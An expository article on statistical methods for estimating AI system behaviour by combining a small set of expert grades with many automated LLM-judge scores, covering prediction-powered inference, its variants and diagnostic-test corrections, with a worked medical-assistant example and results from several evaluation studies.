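# Combining scarce expert grades with automated scores to assess AI systems

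## Expert grades, automated scores and the quantity to be estimated

When qualified people can judge only a small part of what an AI system produces, evaluators can combine these expert grades with automated scores to measure how the system behaves. They may want to know what share of a medical assistant's answers would harm a patient, or what share of a coding agent's patches a software project would accept. Experts can determine this for individual outputs, but in practice they grade only a few hundred. A program can score every output for almost nothing, but it makes mistakes, and nobody knows beforehand how many or in which direction. The methods in this field use the expert grades to learn how the automated scores err, and use the many automated scores to make the estimate more precise than it would be with expert grades alone.

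Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats combining expert grades with automated scores as two-stage sampling, an established design that predates language models. Investigators take a cheap measurement on every unit and an expensive one on a subsample. The new part is the cheap measurement, which is now often the verdict of a large language model (LLM).

### Why experts grade so little, and what stands in for them

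An *expert grade* is a judgement of one output by a person qualified to make it. Such grades are scarce because careful reading is slow and few people are qualified to do it. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had business experts grade the answers of six language models to 413 management problems. An expert took around five hours to grade the six answers to one problem, and two experts graded each answer, so the grading took more than 4,000 hours in total. In medicine, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reports that evaluators commonly use a model in place of physicians because physicians are hard to recruit.

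An *automated proxy* is any cheap machine measure meant to track expert grades. The most common is an *automated judge*, a language model that reads a question and an answer, often with a rubric, and returns a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was among the first systematic studies of this practice. It found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other, and this result did much to make automated judges credible. A similar proxy is a classifier, a model fine-tuned to map an output directly to a score. For code, the usual proxy is a test suite, which runs the program and checks its behaviour.

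Ratings from crowd workers and ordinary users come from people, but like automated scores they are plentiful substitutes for another measure, and they can be poor ones. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 participants each used one of six models after reading a page that described it accurately, oversold it or undersold it. Before use, the oversold group rated their models higher than the undersold group did. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed, although the quality of the finished work depended only on which model people had used.

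### Patches that pass the tests

A test suite gives each patch a clear pass or fail, which can make it seem a safer proxy than an opinion. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked that assumption in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. It scores an AI agent's proposed change (a pull request, or PR) by running tests on it. METR recruited four maintainers (the people who decide what enters a project's code) from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, without being told which patches were written by AI. To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of those, and METR divided the AI systems'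 merge rates by that figure.

After this adjustment, the test pass rate was on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the rate at which maintainers would merge the patches. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed would not have been merged, for reasons ranging from poor style to failure to fix the problem. The tests seem to have rarely failed valid patches. In a small side check of patches that had failed, maintainers found valid work for only 1 of 27 problems.

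METR notes that the agents had one attempt and, unlike human developers, could not respond to comments, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may well differ for current systems. But testing more patches would not remove such a gap, and the gap also affects other numbers computed from the scores. For example, METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions, though METR warns that both figures are unstable.

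### The target quantity and a running example

Passing a fixed set of tests and being fit to merge are different properties, and an evaluator has to choose between them before estimating anything. The *target quantity* is the number the evaluation is meant to estimate. A usable definition specifies which outputs count, what property matters and whose judgement decides. If the target is the share of patches that maintainers would merge, the pass rate is a different number that provides evidence, possibly good evidence, about the target.

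In an invented example, an assistant answers medical questions from the public, and the target quantity, θ, is the share of all its answers that clinicians would call harmful. An automated judge scores 10,000 answers and flags 18% as harmful. Clinicians grade another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same stream, and the judge scores those too. These 200 answers, which have both an expert grade and an automated score, are the *calibration set*.

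| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Clinicians: acceptable | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 34 | 166 | 200 |

For answer i, let Yᵢ be 1 if clinicians would call it harmful and 0 otherwise, and let Fᵢ be 1 if the judge flags it and 0 otherwise. N = 10,000 answers have only F, and n = 200 have both. The target θ is the average of Y over the whole stream. For now, we treat the clinicians' grades as correct. This is a simplification, because experts can disagree. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the patches their own projects had merged. We return to disagreement among experts later.

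### What the clinicians' grades give

The clinicians found 20 harmful answers in 200, so the expert-only estimate is 10%. A different random 200 would have given a slightly different share. The *standard error* is the typical size of that variation from sample to sample, and for a share p it is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.10 × 0.90/200) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives a 95% *confidence interval* of about 5.8 to 14.2%. The 95% describes the procedure: if many teams each drew their own 200 answers and built an interval in this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain θ. It is not the probability that this particular interval does.

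The interval around the expert-only estimate is too wide for a regulator to tell whether fewer than 8% of the answers are harmful. The standard error falls only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it would take 800 grades instead of 200.

A standard error reflects only the sources of variation included in its calculation. METR's gap of 24.2 points has a standard error of 2.7 points, which implies an interval of roughly 19 to 30 points. But METR divided by 68%, a figure that comes from only 47 patches. By the formula above, that figure has a standard error of nearly 7 points, and METR notes that its intervals leave this uncertainty out.

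Several methods in later sections are Bayesian, which means they describe uncertainty with a probability distribution on θ itself. The *prior* is that distribution before seeing the data, and the *posterior* is the distribution after seeing them. A 95% *credible interval* is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, so given the prior and the model, θ lies in this range with probability 95%. Many people wrongly interpret a confidence interval this way.

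With a flat prior, which treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the 20 harmful answers the clinicians found among 200 give a posterior with mean 21/202, or 10.4%, and a credible interval of roughly 6.6 to 15%. That is close to the confidence interval, as usually happens when the prior contains little information. A stronger prior has more effect. If an analyst's prior, based on earlier versions of the assistant, carried the same weight as 100 graded answers, 5 of them harmful, the posterior mean would be 25/300, or 8.3%. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the earlier versions resemble the present one.

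### What the judge's scores give

The judge flagged 18% of 10,000 answers. The same formula gives a standard error of 0.38 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 17.2 to 18.8%, less than a fifth as wide as the clinicians' interval. The arithmetic is right, but the interval estimates the share of answers this judge would flag, not the share clinicians would judge harmful. On the calibration set, the judge flagged 34 answers, while the clinicians found 20 harmful. The judge-only interval lies entirely above the expert-only interval.

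Two sorts of error are at work here. *Random error* changes from sample to sample and shrinks as the sample grows. *Bias* is the part that stays. If b is the average of F − Y over the stream, then the judge's average flag rate settles at θ + b, however many answers it scores. The calibration set puts b at (18 − 4)/200, or +7 points. A standard way of adding up the two is the mean squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance,

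where the variance is the square of the standard error. For the judge alone, with b at 7 points, the square root of this sum is 7.0 points, nearly all of it bias. For the clinicians alone, whose bias is zero by assumption, it is 2.1. By this reckoning about 18 randomly chosen expert grades would serve as well as the judge's 10,000 scores. The 7 points are themselves an estimate from 200 answers, so the comparison is rough, but no plausible revision would make the judge-only interval honest.

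A judge can be erratic on single outputs and still have little bias. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compares five judges with human experts on 302 answers. One of them, Grok 4.3, often scored answers far above or far below the expert score, but its errors mostly cancelled in the average. Such a judge is nearly useless for deciding about a single answer, but it may distort an estimated average less than a judge whose errors are smaller but all in the same direction.

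Running the judge again does not reveal a systematic error. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found two that gave almost identical verdicts on repeated runs but clearly favoured an answer for its position in the pair. Many writers use "bias" to mean this kind of sensitivity to irrelevant features. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve types, including preferences for long answers and for answers with citations, and distinguishes them from errors caused by a judge's lack of knowledge. Here, "bias" has its statistical meaning of average error, whatever the cause.

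The running example may understate how much a judge can differ from experts. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) examines how often clinical models give confident advice on insufficient evidence. On 120 answers, the judge, GPT-5.4-nano, called 44% unsafe, while the majority of three physicians called 6.7% unsafe. In a separate set of 66 answers, the judge flagged all 6 that the physicians' majority found unsafe, but also almost half of the safe ones. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also scored 3,534 of the answers that GPT-5.4-nano had scored. In 1,147 cases only GPT-5.4-nano called the answer unsafe, and in 15 cases only Sonnet did. The two judges' unsafe rates differed by 54 percentage points for answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash and by under 5 for those from Grok 4.3, so a comparison of the two systems would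 depend heavily on the choice of judge. The exact rates deserve little weight because this is a single-author preprint with very few cases that physicians found unsafe, but disagreement this lopsided is hard to attribute to chance.

Automated judges can be too lenient as well as too severe. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges scored 50 answers that clinicians had also graded, and all four leaned towards leniency. GPT-5.5 was too lenient on 16 answers and too strict on 1. A judge's bias can also change with the task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the physicians' average score on one set of diagnostic cases and fell below it on another. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a judge's bias will have the same size, or even the same sign, as in another study.

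### Why agreement is not enough

Evaluators usually justify a judge by showing that it agrees with experts. As Kim describes it, they collect expert ratings on a convenient sample, compute an agreement statistic and, if it clears some threshold, rely on the judge alone from then on. The simplest statistic is the share of outputs on which judge and expert give the same verdict. In the running example, that share is (16 + 162)/200, or 89%. A program that never flagged anything would do slightly better, agreeing with the clinicians on 180 of the 200 answers, or 90%.

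*Cohen's kappa* is the standard remedy for this. It compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. The program that never flags scores 0, and the judge in the example scores 0.53. The correction for chance can be large. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, has a kappa of only about 0.48, though part of that drop occurs because their agreement figure leaves out the pairs that humans called a tie. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a judge as human-like if its average kappa with human graders is within one standard deviation of the human average, which was 0.801.

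Kappa deals with chance, but it does not measure bias. Call the judge in the running example judge A, and compare it with a judge B that produces this table on the same 200 answers:

| | Judge B flags | Judge B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: harmful | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Clinicians: acceptable | 11 | 169 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Judge B also agrees with the clinicians on 178 answers, or 89%. But it flags 10% of the answers, the same share as the clinicians, while judge A flags 17%. Each judge makes 22 mistakes: A has 18 false alarms and 4 misses, and B has 11 of each. Agreement depends on the sum of false alarms and misses, and bias depends on their difference. With 22 mistakes and 20 harmful answers, a judge's flag rate could be anywhere from 9 points too low to 11 points too high with the same agreement.

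Kappa ranks the two judges in the wrong order for estimating the share of harmful answers. Judge A scores 0.53 and judge B only 0.39, because B misses more than half of the harmful answers. A is therefore the better filter for catching harmful answers, but B's uncorrected average gives a better estimate of their share.

Correlation has a similar limitation, since a judge that added 20 points to every expert score would correlate perfectly with the experts. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges had similar, weak correlations with human ratings (0.275 and 0.340, with widely overlapping intervals), but one scored 23.0 points too high on average and the other 9.5. Arnal and colleagues found a subtler problem. Their automated judge's rankings of answers correlated more strongly with an individual expert's (0.47 to 0.51) than two experts' rankings did with each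 other (0.34 to 0.43). The judge also put the six models in the right order, but on a five-point scale it gave the best model 4.54 where the experts gave 4.14, and the worst 2.72 where they gave 3.04. This widened the gap between best and worst from 1.10 to 1.82.

Automated judges can agree closely with experts. In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that respond to computer break-ins, the average of three judges correlated at 0.96 with a security expert's grades, and the judges were only slightly stricter. This comparison used one expert working with a detailed rubric, so the result may not transfer to other settings. Kim cites work on empathic communication in which the kappa between experts and a judge ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions of the same task. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

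*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared automated judges with clinicians on whether medical answers were complete. Even when their verdicts matched, their explanations rarely did, so a judge that agrees with clinicians on one set of answers may not agree with them on another.

Kim objects most strongly when evaluators discard the expert ratings after validation and report the judge's average. In the running example, they would be discarding the 18 false alarms and 4 misses, the only evidence of how far the 18% is from the truth.

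## Correcting the automated average with a sample of expert grades

In the running example, the judge's bias, as estimated from the calibration set, is 7 points. Subtracting this from the judge's 18% for the 10,000 answers that clinicians never saw (the *pool*) gives 11%.

This is the original form of *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). It removes the bias, but here adding 10,000 judge scores makes the estimate slightly less precise. The standard error is 2.3 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the clinicians' grades alone. Giving the judge's scores less weight fixes this.

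### The estimator

Let Ȳ be the average expert grade in the calibration set, F̄ₙ the judge's average on the same answers, and F̄ₚ the judge's average on the pool. The corrected estimate is

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(F̄ₚ − F̄ₙ),

where λ (lambda) sets how much weight the judge gets. With λ = 0 the judge drops out and only the expert grades remain. With λ = 1 the formula gives 10 + (18 − 17) = 11%, the same as the subtraction above.

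The term in brackets compares the share of answers the judge flagged in the pool (18%) with the share it flagged in the calibration set (17%). The difference suggests that the 200 graded answers happened to include slightly too few harmful ones, so the estimate moves up a little from the clinicians' 10%. How far it should move depends on how closely the judge's flags correlate with actual harm.

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however bad the judge is. Both sets of answers are random draws from the same stream, so F̄ₚ and F̄ₙ have the same expected value. Their difference therefore averages zero, and so does λ times that difference. This leaves the expected value of Ȳ, which is θ. The judge's quality affects only the variance, so the estimate would be unbiased even if the judge flagged answers by tossing a coin, or flagged every safe answer and passed every harmful one.

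### How much weight to give the judge

To find the variance, rewrite the estimate as the average of Y − λF over the calibration set plus λ times the judge's average on the pool. The two parts come from separate samples, so their variances add:

variance = Var(Y − λF)/n + λ²Var(F)/N

= Var(Y)/n + λ²Var(F)(1/n + 1/N) − 2λCov(Y, F)/n.

Cov(Y, F) is the covariance, which is positive when the judge tends to flag the answers that clinicians call harmful. As λ grows, the last term lowers the variance and the middle term raises it. The variance is smallest at

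λ* = Cov(Y, F) / [(1 + n/N)Var(F)].

In the running example, the judge and the clinicians both marked 16 of the 200 answers, so the covariance is 16/200 − 0.10 × 0.17 = 0.063. The variance of the flags is 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.141, and n/N is 0.02. The best λ is therefore 0.063/(1.02 × 0.141), or about 0.44.

| λ | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
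| 0 (clinicians alone) | 10.0% | 2.1 points | 5.8 to 14.2% | 200 |
| 0.44 (best) | 10.4% | 1.8 points | 7.0 to 13.9% | 288 |
| 1 (original PPI) | 11.0% | 2.3 points | 6.4 to 15.6% | 167 |

The *effective sample size* is the number of expert grades that would give the same precision without a judge. Using the judge's scores raises it by about 88 with the best λ and lowers it by 33 with λ = 1.

Full weight (λ = 1) does badly here because the judge made 22 mistakes on the calibration set, which contains only 20 harmful answers. The differences between judge and clinicians vary more than the clinicians' own grades do, so estimating the average difference is harder than estimating the share of harmful answers directly. A variance formula in Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, implies that λ = 1 beats the expert grades alone only when the best λ is above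 one half. When the harmful behaviour is rare, the best λ can be one half or less even for a fairly accurate judge.

With the best λ, the variance becomes

(Var(Y)/n) × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)],

where ρ is the correlation between expert grades and judge scores. In the example ρ is 0.56. If the pool is very large, a correlation of 0.5 makes the grades worth a third more, and it takes a correlation of about 0.7 to double their worth. At 0.96, the figure that SecRespond reported for its judges and its security expert, each grade would be worth almost 13.

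Correlation ignores bias, so it was a poor guide to whether a judge's raw average could be trusted. Once the correction has removed the bias, correlation determines how much a judge helps. This reverses the earlier comparison of judges A and B. Judge B had the better raw average, but its correlation with the clinicians is only 0.39, so with its own best λ it would raise the effective sample size to about 235, compared with 288 for judge A.

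By the same formula, a bigger pool of judge scores would add little. The effective sample size would be about 270 with 1,000 judge scores instead of 10,000, and 291 with infinitely many.

If the judge only answers yes or no, no other way of using the verdicts gives a more precise estimate, at least in large samples. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove this in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) by comparing the estimator with a theoretical lower limit on the variance. The ideal procedure replaces each verdict with the average expert grade for answers that received that verdict. In the example, clinicians found 16 of the 34 flagged answers harmful (47%) and 4 of the 166 unflagged ones (2.4%). Weighting these rates by the shares of flagged and unflagged answers in the pool gives 0.18 × 47% + 0.82 × 2.4%, which is again 10.4%. The results match because using a single weight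 λ is equivalent to fitting a straight line from verdicts to expected grades, and with only two possible verdicts a straight line can fit both averages exactly. If the judge gives scores from 1 to 5, the true relation may be curved, and a more flexible fit can then do better than any λ.

### Where the method came from

The estimator comes from the two-stage sampling described earlier, which survey statisticians also call *double sampling*. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the original PPI estimate of an average is algebraically identical to the difference estimator that Cassel and colleagues published in 1976. The version with a tuned λ, called PPI++, corresponds to the generalised regression estimator, another standard survey tool. In surveys, the easily obtained data usually came from census or administrative records.

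Survey statisticians usually treat the pool as the whole population of interest, whereas the PPI papers treat it as a sample from a larger one. If clinicians had graded 200 of 10,000 answers and only those 10,000 mattered, the judge's average over them would have no sampling error. Mozer finds that the choice between these treatments makes almost no difference when the pool is much larger than the calibration set.

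A second line of descent runs through causal inference, where researchers developed *doubly robust* estimators for data with missing outcomes. Let Rᵢ be 1 if experts graded answer i and 0 otherwise, and let πᵢ be the probability that they would grade it. Over all M answers, graded or not, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/M) Σ [λFᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − λFᵢ)].

Each answer contributes its weighted judge score, and each graded answer also contributes a correction, which counts for more if that answer was unlikely to be graded. When all answers are equally likely to be graded, this is the estimator above, except that the graded answers also count towards the judge's overall average. In the general form, any prediction of Y can replace λF. The estimator gets its name because it converges on the true value if either the grading probabilities or the predictions are right. An evaluator who draws the calibration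 set knows the probabilities, so the estimate converges even if the predictions are wrong.

In 2018, Chaganty and colleagues proposed a way to debias automatic text metrics in language processing. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the correction its current name and extended it from averages to quantiles and regression coefficients, with no assumptions about the model that supplies the predictions. PPI++ followed later that year. According to *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the 2018 method is nearly the same as PPI++ when the target is an average.

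The extension to regression is useful when an evaluator wants to know, for example, how the risk of harm changes with question length. Ordinary regression finds the coefficients for which a certain average, computed from Y and the question's features, is zero. The prediction-powered version computes that average on the pool with judge scores in place of Y, then uses the calibration set to estimate and remove the resulting error.

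### A Bayesian version

*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) obtains the interval by simulation. The analyst expresses θ in terms of simpler unknown quantities and gives each a posterior distribution. Drawing one random value from each posterior and combining the values gives one estimate of θ. The middle 95% of 10,000 such estimates forms the credible interval.

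For a yes-or-no judge, the *chain rule estimate* of Hofer and colleagues combines the judge's flag rate, the share of flagged answers that are harmful and the share of unflagged answers that are harmful. In the running example, the posterior for the flag rate comes from 1,800 flags in 10,000 answers. The posteriors for the other two come from the expert-graded answers, where 16 of 34 flagged answers and 4 of 166 unflagged answers were harmful. With their weak prior for proportions, the posterior mean of θ is about 10.7% and the credible interval runs from roughly 7.3% to 14.4%. The interval extends further above the mean than below it because, with only four harmful answers among the unflagged ones, the posterior for that share is skewed toward higher values.

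Unlike a confidence interval, the posterior gives the probability that the harm rate is below a chosen threshold. In this example, a regulator would find a probability of about 6% that fewer than 8% of answers are harmful. Using the clinicians' grades alone, with the same weak prior, the probability would be about 15%. These figures depend on the prior, but only mildly when the priors are weak and there are 200 grades.

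Hofer and colleagues tested the chain rule estimate on ten question-answering systems. People had graded 300 answers from each system, and Gemini Pro had judged about 3,300 more. Its intervals were on average 81% as wide as those from the human grades alone, compared with 91% for original PPI. On average, the chain rule estimate needed about 162 human grades to match the interval the usual method gave with nearly 300. PPI with a tuned λ did slightly better, at 79%, so the improvement came from weighting the judge's scores properly. Hofer and colleagues say that the Bayesian approach does not itself shorten the intervals, and the widths hardly changed when they replaced the posterior draws with repeated resampling of the data.

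The Bayesian approach makes it easy to design estimates for unusual cases. If the judge sometimes declines to answer, the estimate can treat "unknown" as a third verdict with its own harm rate. For numerical scores, Hofer and colleagues split the outputs into five groups by score and corrected each group separately. With 300 grades, the intervals on four datasets were 71 to 93% as wide as those from human grades alone, compared with 86 to 97% for original PPI. With fewer than about 100 to 150 grades, the advantage disappeared because each group had too few grades for a reliable correction.

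Hofer and colleagues also used the method to compare two systems at a time, on 59 pairs in which one system was known to be better. With 100 human-labelled examples, the ordinary test detected the difference in 54% of the pairs and the chain rule test in 76%. They derived these comparisons from separate ratings of each answer, so direct human preferences might give different results.

### Ranking metrics and selective use of the judge

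A common measure of search engines is Precision@K, the share of the top K results for a query that are relevant. People grade individual results, but the metric is calculated for a whole query. To give each query one automated score, *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) asks the judge how likely each result is to be relevant, calculates the probability of every possible pattern of relevant and irrelevant results among the top K, and uses these probabilities to average the metric over the patterns. PPI++ can then correct the automated scores. For Precision@K, each score equals the average of the K relevance probabilities, but the longer calculation would matter for metrics that depend on combinations of results.

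They tested the method on a public dataset of shopping queries, with 30 queries graded by humans and 60,000 scored by a model. The human grades alone had a standard error of 4.45 percentage points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's scores reduced it to 3.50, and adding Claude 3 Haiku's reduced it to 3.86 at about a twelfth of the cost. But another table in the paper gives 4.45 for Sonnet in what appears to be the same setting, which would mean no gain. The sampling distributions come from only 50 resampled sets of grades, so each standard error is uncertain by around 10%, and the size of the improvement remains unclear.

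*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026), a short follow-up, finds that the gain levels off once the pool is about 100 times as large as the graded set. The variance formula predicts this, because n/N is then only 0.01 and further judge scores can hardly change the variance.

Divekar and Majumder also used PRECISE to choose between three versions of a live shopping search, with 100 queries graded by humans and 8,400 scored by the automated judge. They report that it picked the version that later won in a trial with real customers, where daily sales rose by 4.07%, against 1.74% for the runner-up. However, the human grades alone put the winner ahead of the runner-up on all six measures in the paper, while the corrected estimates did so on only three. The judge's scores alone slightly favored the runner-up. The trial is good evidence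 for collecting human grades, but it does not show that PPI improved the decision.

Another extension deals with judges that are good at some outputs and bad at others. A single λ applies to all of them, so useful and misleading scores can cancel out. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which they cancel completely. The true outcome Y rises steadily with a feature X, apart from random noise, but the prediction is U-shaped, falling until X reaches its average and rising after that. Prediction and outcome are uncorrelated over the whole range, so the best λ is zero and PPI++ gains nothing. They rise together when X is above its average, and using the predictions only there reduces the variance by up to 16%, depending on how noisy the outcome is.

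Xu and Sun call this *filtered PPI*. An evaluator of a medical assistant might use the judge's scores for questions about drug doses and ignore them for questions about mental health. The estimate stays unbiased because the same filter applies to the judge's scores in the pool and in the calibration set, so the difference between the two averages is still zero in expectation. The clinicians' grades for the ignored topics still count. The filter may depend only on things known about every output, such as its topic, and never on the expert grade. Because the evaluator has to use the grades to learn where the judge is useful, Xu and Sun use a leave-one-out procedure that lets the same grades also be used to estimate the average.

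### When the graded answers are not a random sample

The argument for unbiasedness relied on the calibration set and the pool having the same expected judge score. Suppose the evaluator, hoping to find more harmful answers, had sent the clinicians 100 flagged answers and 100 unflagged ones. At the rates in the running example, the clinicians would find about 49 of the 200 harmful, or 24.7%. The judge would have flagged 50% of these answers but only 18% of the pool, so original PPI would give 24.7 + (18 − 50), or about −7%.

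This error is easy to correct because the evaluator knows each answer's chance of being sent to the clinicians. That chance was 100 in 1,800 for each flagged answer and 100 in 8,200 for each unflagged one. With these probabilities, the doubly robust formula again gives 10.4%, whatever the value of λ. Deliberately oversampling flagged answers can even be worthwhile, as a later section explains. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) uses a related method for opinion surveys, adding survey weights to the PPI formulas.

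No such repair exists when the chance of grading depends on the unknown grade itself. If clinicians choose which answers to review and skip the difficult ones, the graded answers may look safer than the rest in ways that no recorded feature explains. Song and colleagues simulated this kind of selection with housing data, and every method gave biased results, including the one that used only the labelled cases. Before grading begins, the evaluator needs to plan to draw answers at random, record the selection probabilities and follow up on any answers that reviewers skip. An update to the assistant can cause the same problem, because grades collected beforehand may not describe the judge's errors afterwards. The evaluator then needs new grades.

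An evaluator who compares systems needs a separate correction for each, and therefore expert grades for each, or else a hierarchical model that estimates how much the corrections differ. Suppose the judge's flag rate is 7 points too high for system X and 1 point too high for system Y. An evaluator who pools the grades from both systems might find an average excess of 4 points, but subtracting it from both rates leaves the gap between them wrong by 6 points. Mozer derives this result for the two arms of an experiment and points out that collecting more grades does not reduce the error. The disagreement between Afrasyab's two judges varied enormously from one clinical model to another, which suggests that the problem occurs in practice.

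### When there are too few grades

The intervals in the table assume that the estimate follows a normal distribution over repeated samples. This is reasonable when 20 of 200 answers are harmful, but not when harm is very rare. If only 1% of answers were harmful, about one in seven samples of 200 would contain no harmful answers. Y would then be zero for every answer in the sample, so its variance and its covariance with the judge's scores would also be zero. PPI++ would set λ to zero and report a harm rate of 0% with a standard error of zero, even though the true rate was 1%.

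The total number of grades can hide this problem. In the running example, the harm rate among unflagged answers rests on just four cases, but the evaluator has to apply it to 82% of the stream. That rate accounts for about 2 of the 10.4 points in the estimate.

A Bayesian analysis of the counts avoids the worst failures. With a flat prior, finding no harmful answers among 200 still gives a credible interval that extends to about 1.8%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also offer intervals that do not rely on the normal approximation. Neither approach adds information, so if the interval is too wide for the decision, the evaluator needs more expert grades, preferably of the answers where the judge's errors are hardest to estimate.

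### When the same grades also set the weight

The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, but the λ of 0.44 was estimated from the same 200 grades used in the correction. In large samples this hardly matters. The paper that introduced PPI++ claimed that its intervals always improve on those from labelled data alone, because a useless judge would get a λ near zero. Mani and colleagues show that this holds only as the number of grades becomes large. With few grades, λ is a noisy estimate, and the noise can add more error than the judge removes.

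When scores follow a normal distribution and the pool is very large, they find that PPI++ beats the expert grades alone only if the absolute correlation between judge and experts exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.07 for 200 expert grades and 0.24 for 20. The correlation in the running example, 0.56, is well above both. But the rule can be too optimistic for other kinds of data. On a dataset of protein-structure predictions with a correlation of 0.81, it implies that four grades should be enough, but in the experiment PPI++ began to help at about ten.

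Reusing the grades also introduces a small bias. By the formula of Mani and colleagues, this bias would be about 0.15 percentage points in the running example if the variance of the flags came from the pool, which is small compared with a standard error of 1.8. More seriously, the usual calculation treats λ as if it were known in advance, so it always gives a smaller variance than the expert grades alone would, even when the true variance is larger. With 20 grades from the protein data, the resulting intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

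The standard remedy is *cross-fitting*. The evaluator splits the 200 graded answers into two halves, estimates λ on each half, uses it to correct the other half, and averages the two results. The estimate is exactly unbiased because the λ applied to each half is estimated without that half's grades. However, each λ is noisier because it is estimated from half as many grades. The minimum correlation for normally distributed scores rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.10 for 200 grades and 0.35 for 20. If the judge's scores are pure noise, cross-fitting increases the variance by about 11% with 20 grades and 1% with 200.

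A simpler option is to fix λ beforehand, using a pilot study or an earlier version of the assistant. The value does not have to be exact. In the running example, any λ between 0.3 and 0.6 gives a standard error of about 1.8 points. A poor guess would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it.

The same caution applies to the judge itself. If developers fine-tune a judge on the calibration set, or rewrite its rubric until it matches those 200 grades, its errors there will be smaller than its errors elsewhere, so the correction will be too small and the interval too narrow. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and found that it lowered coverage in their housing data. Even a light adjustment counts as double-dipping, as when Divekar and Majumder recalibrated their judge's probabilities on the same graded queries that they used to correct it. Developers can avoid the problem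 by tuning the judge on separate grades. Where grades are too scarce for that, they can extend cross-fitting to the tuning step, so that the judge is never tuned on the answers used to correct it.

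## Modelling the judge's error rates, and what happens when they change

The corrections in the previous section rely on the judge's average error over one stream of answers. That average depends on the share of answers that are harmful (the harm rate), because the judge misses some harmful answers and raises false alarms on some acceptable ones. If the harm rate changes, the average error changes even when the judge's rates of misses and false alarms stay the same. An older approach, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests, estimates these two rates separately.

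### The judge as a diagnostic test

*Sensitivity* and *specificity* are terms from medical testing. For a judge that looks for harm, sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers it passes. In the running example, the judge flagged 16 of the 20 answers that clinicians called harmful, so its sensitivity is 0.80. It passed 162 of the 180 acceptable answers, so its specificity is 0.90.

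The judge's flags are a mixture of correct detections and false alarms. If the harm rate is θ, the expected flag rate is

flag rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Collecting the terms that contain θ turns this into a straight line:

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + J × θ, with J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

The slope J is *Youden's J*, which is 0.70 here. Each extra percentage point of harm raises the flag rate by 0.7 points. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge with a J of 0 flags harmful and acceptable answers equally often, so its flag rate carries no information about harm. Solving the equation for θ gives

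θ̂ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / J.

This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 as a way to use screening results to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for automated judges. In the running example it gives (0.18 + 0.90 − 1)/0.70, or 11.4%.

The straight line also shows when the judge's raw average is too high or too low. This judge would flag 10% of answers even if none were harmful. Its raw average is too high when the true harm rate is below one third, and too low when it is above that. For judge B from the first section, the crossing point is 10%, which happens to be the harm rate in the calibration set, so its raw average looked very accurate there. If 20% of the answers had been harmful, judge B would have flagged only about 14% of all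 answers.

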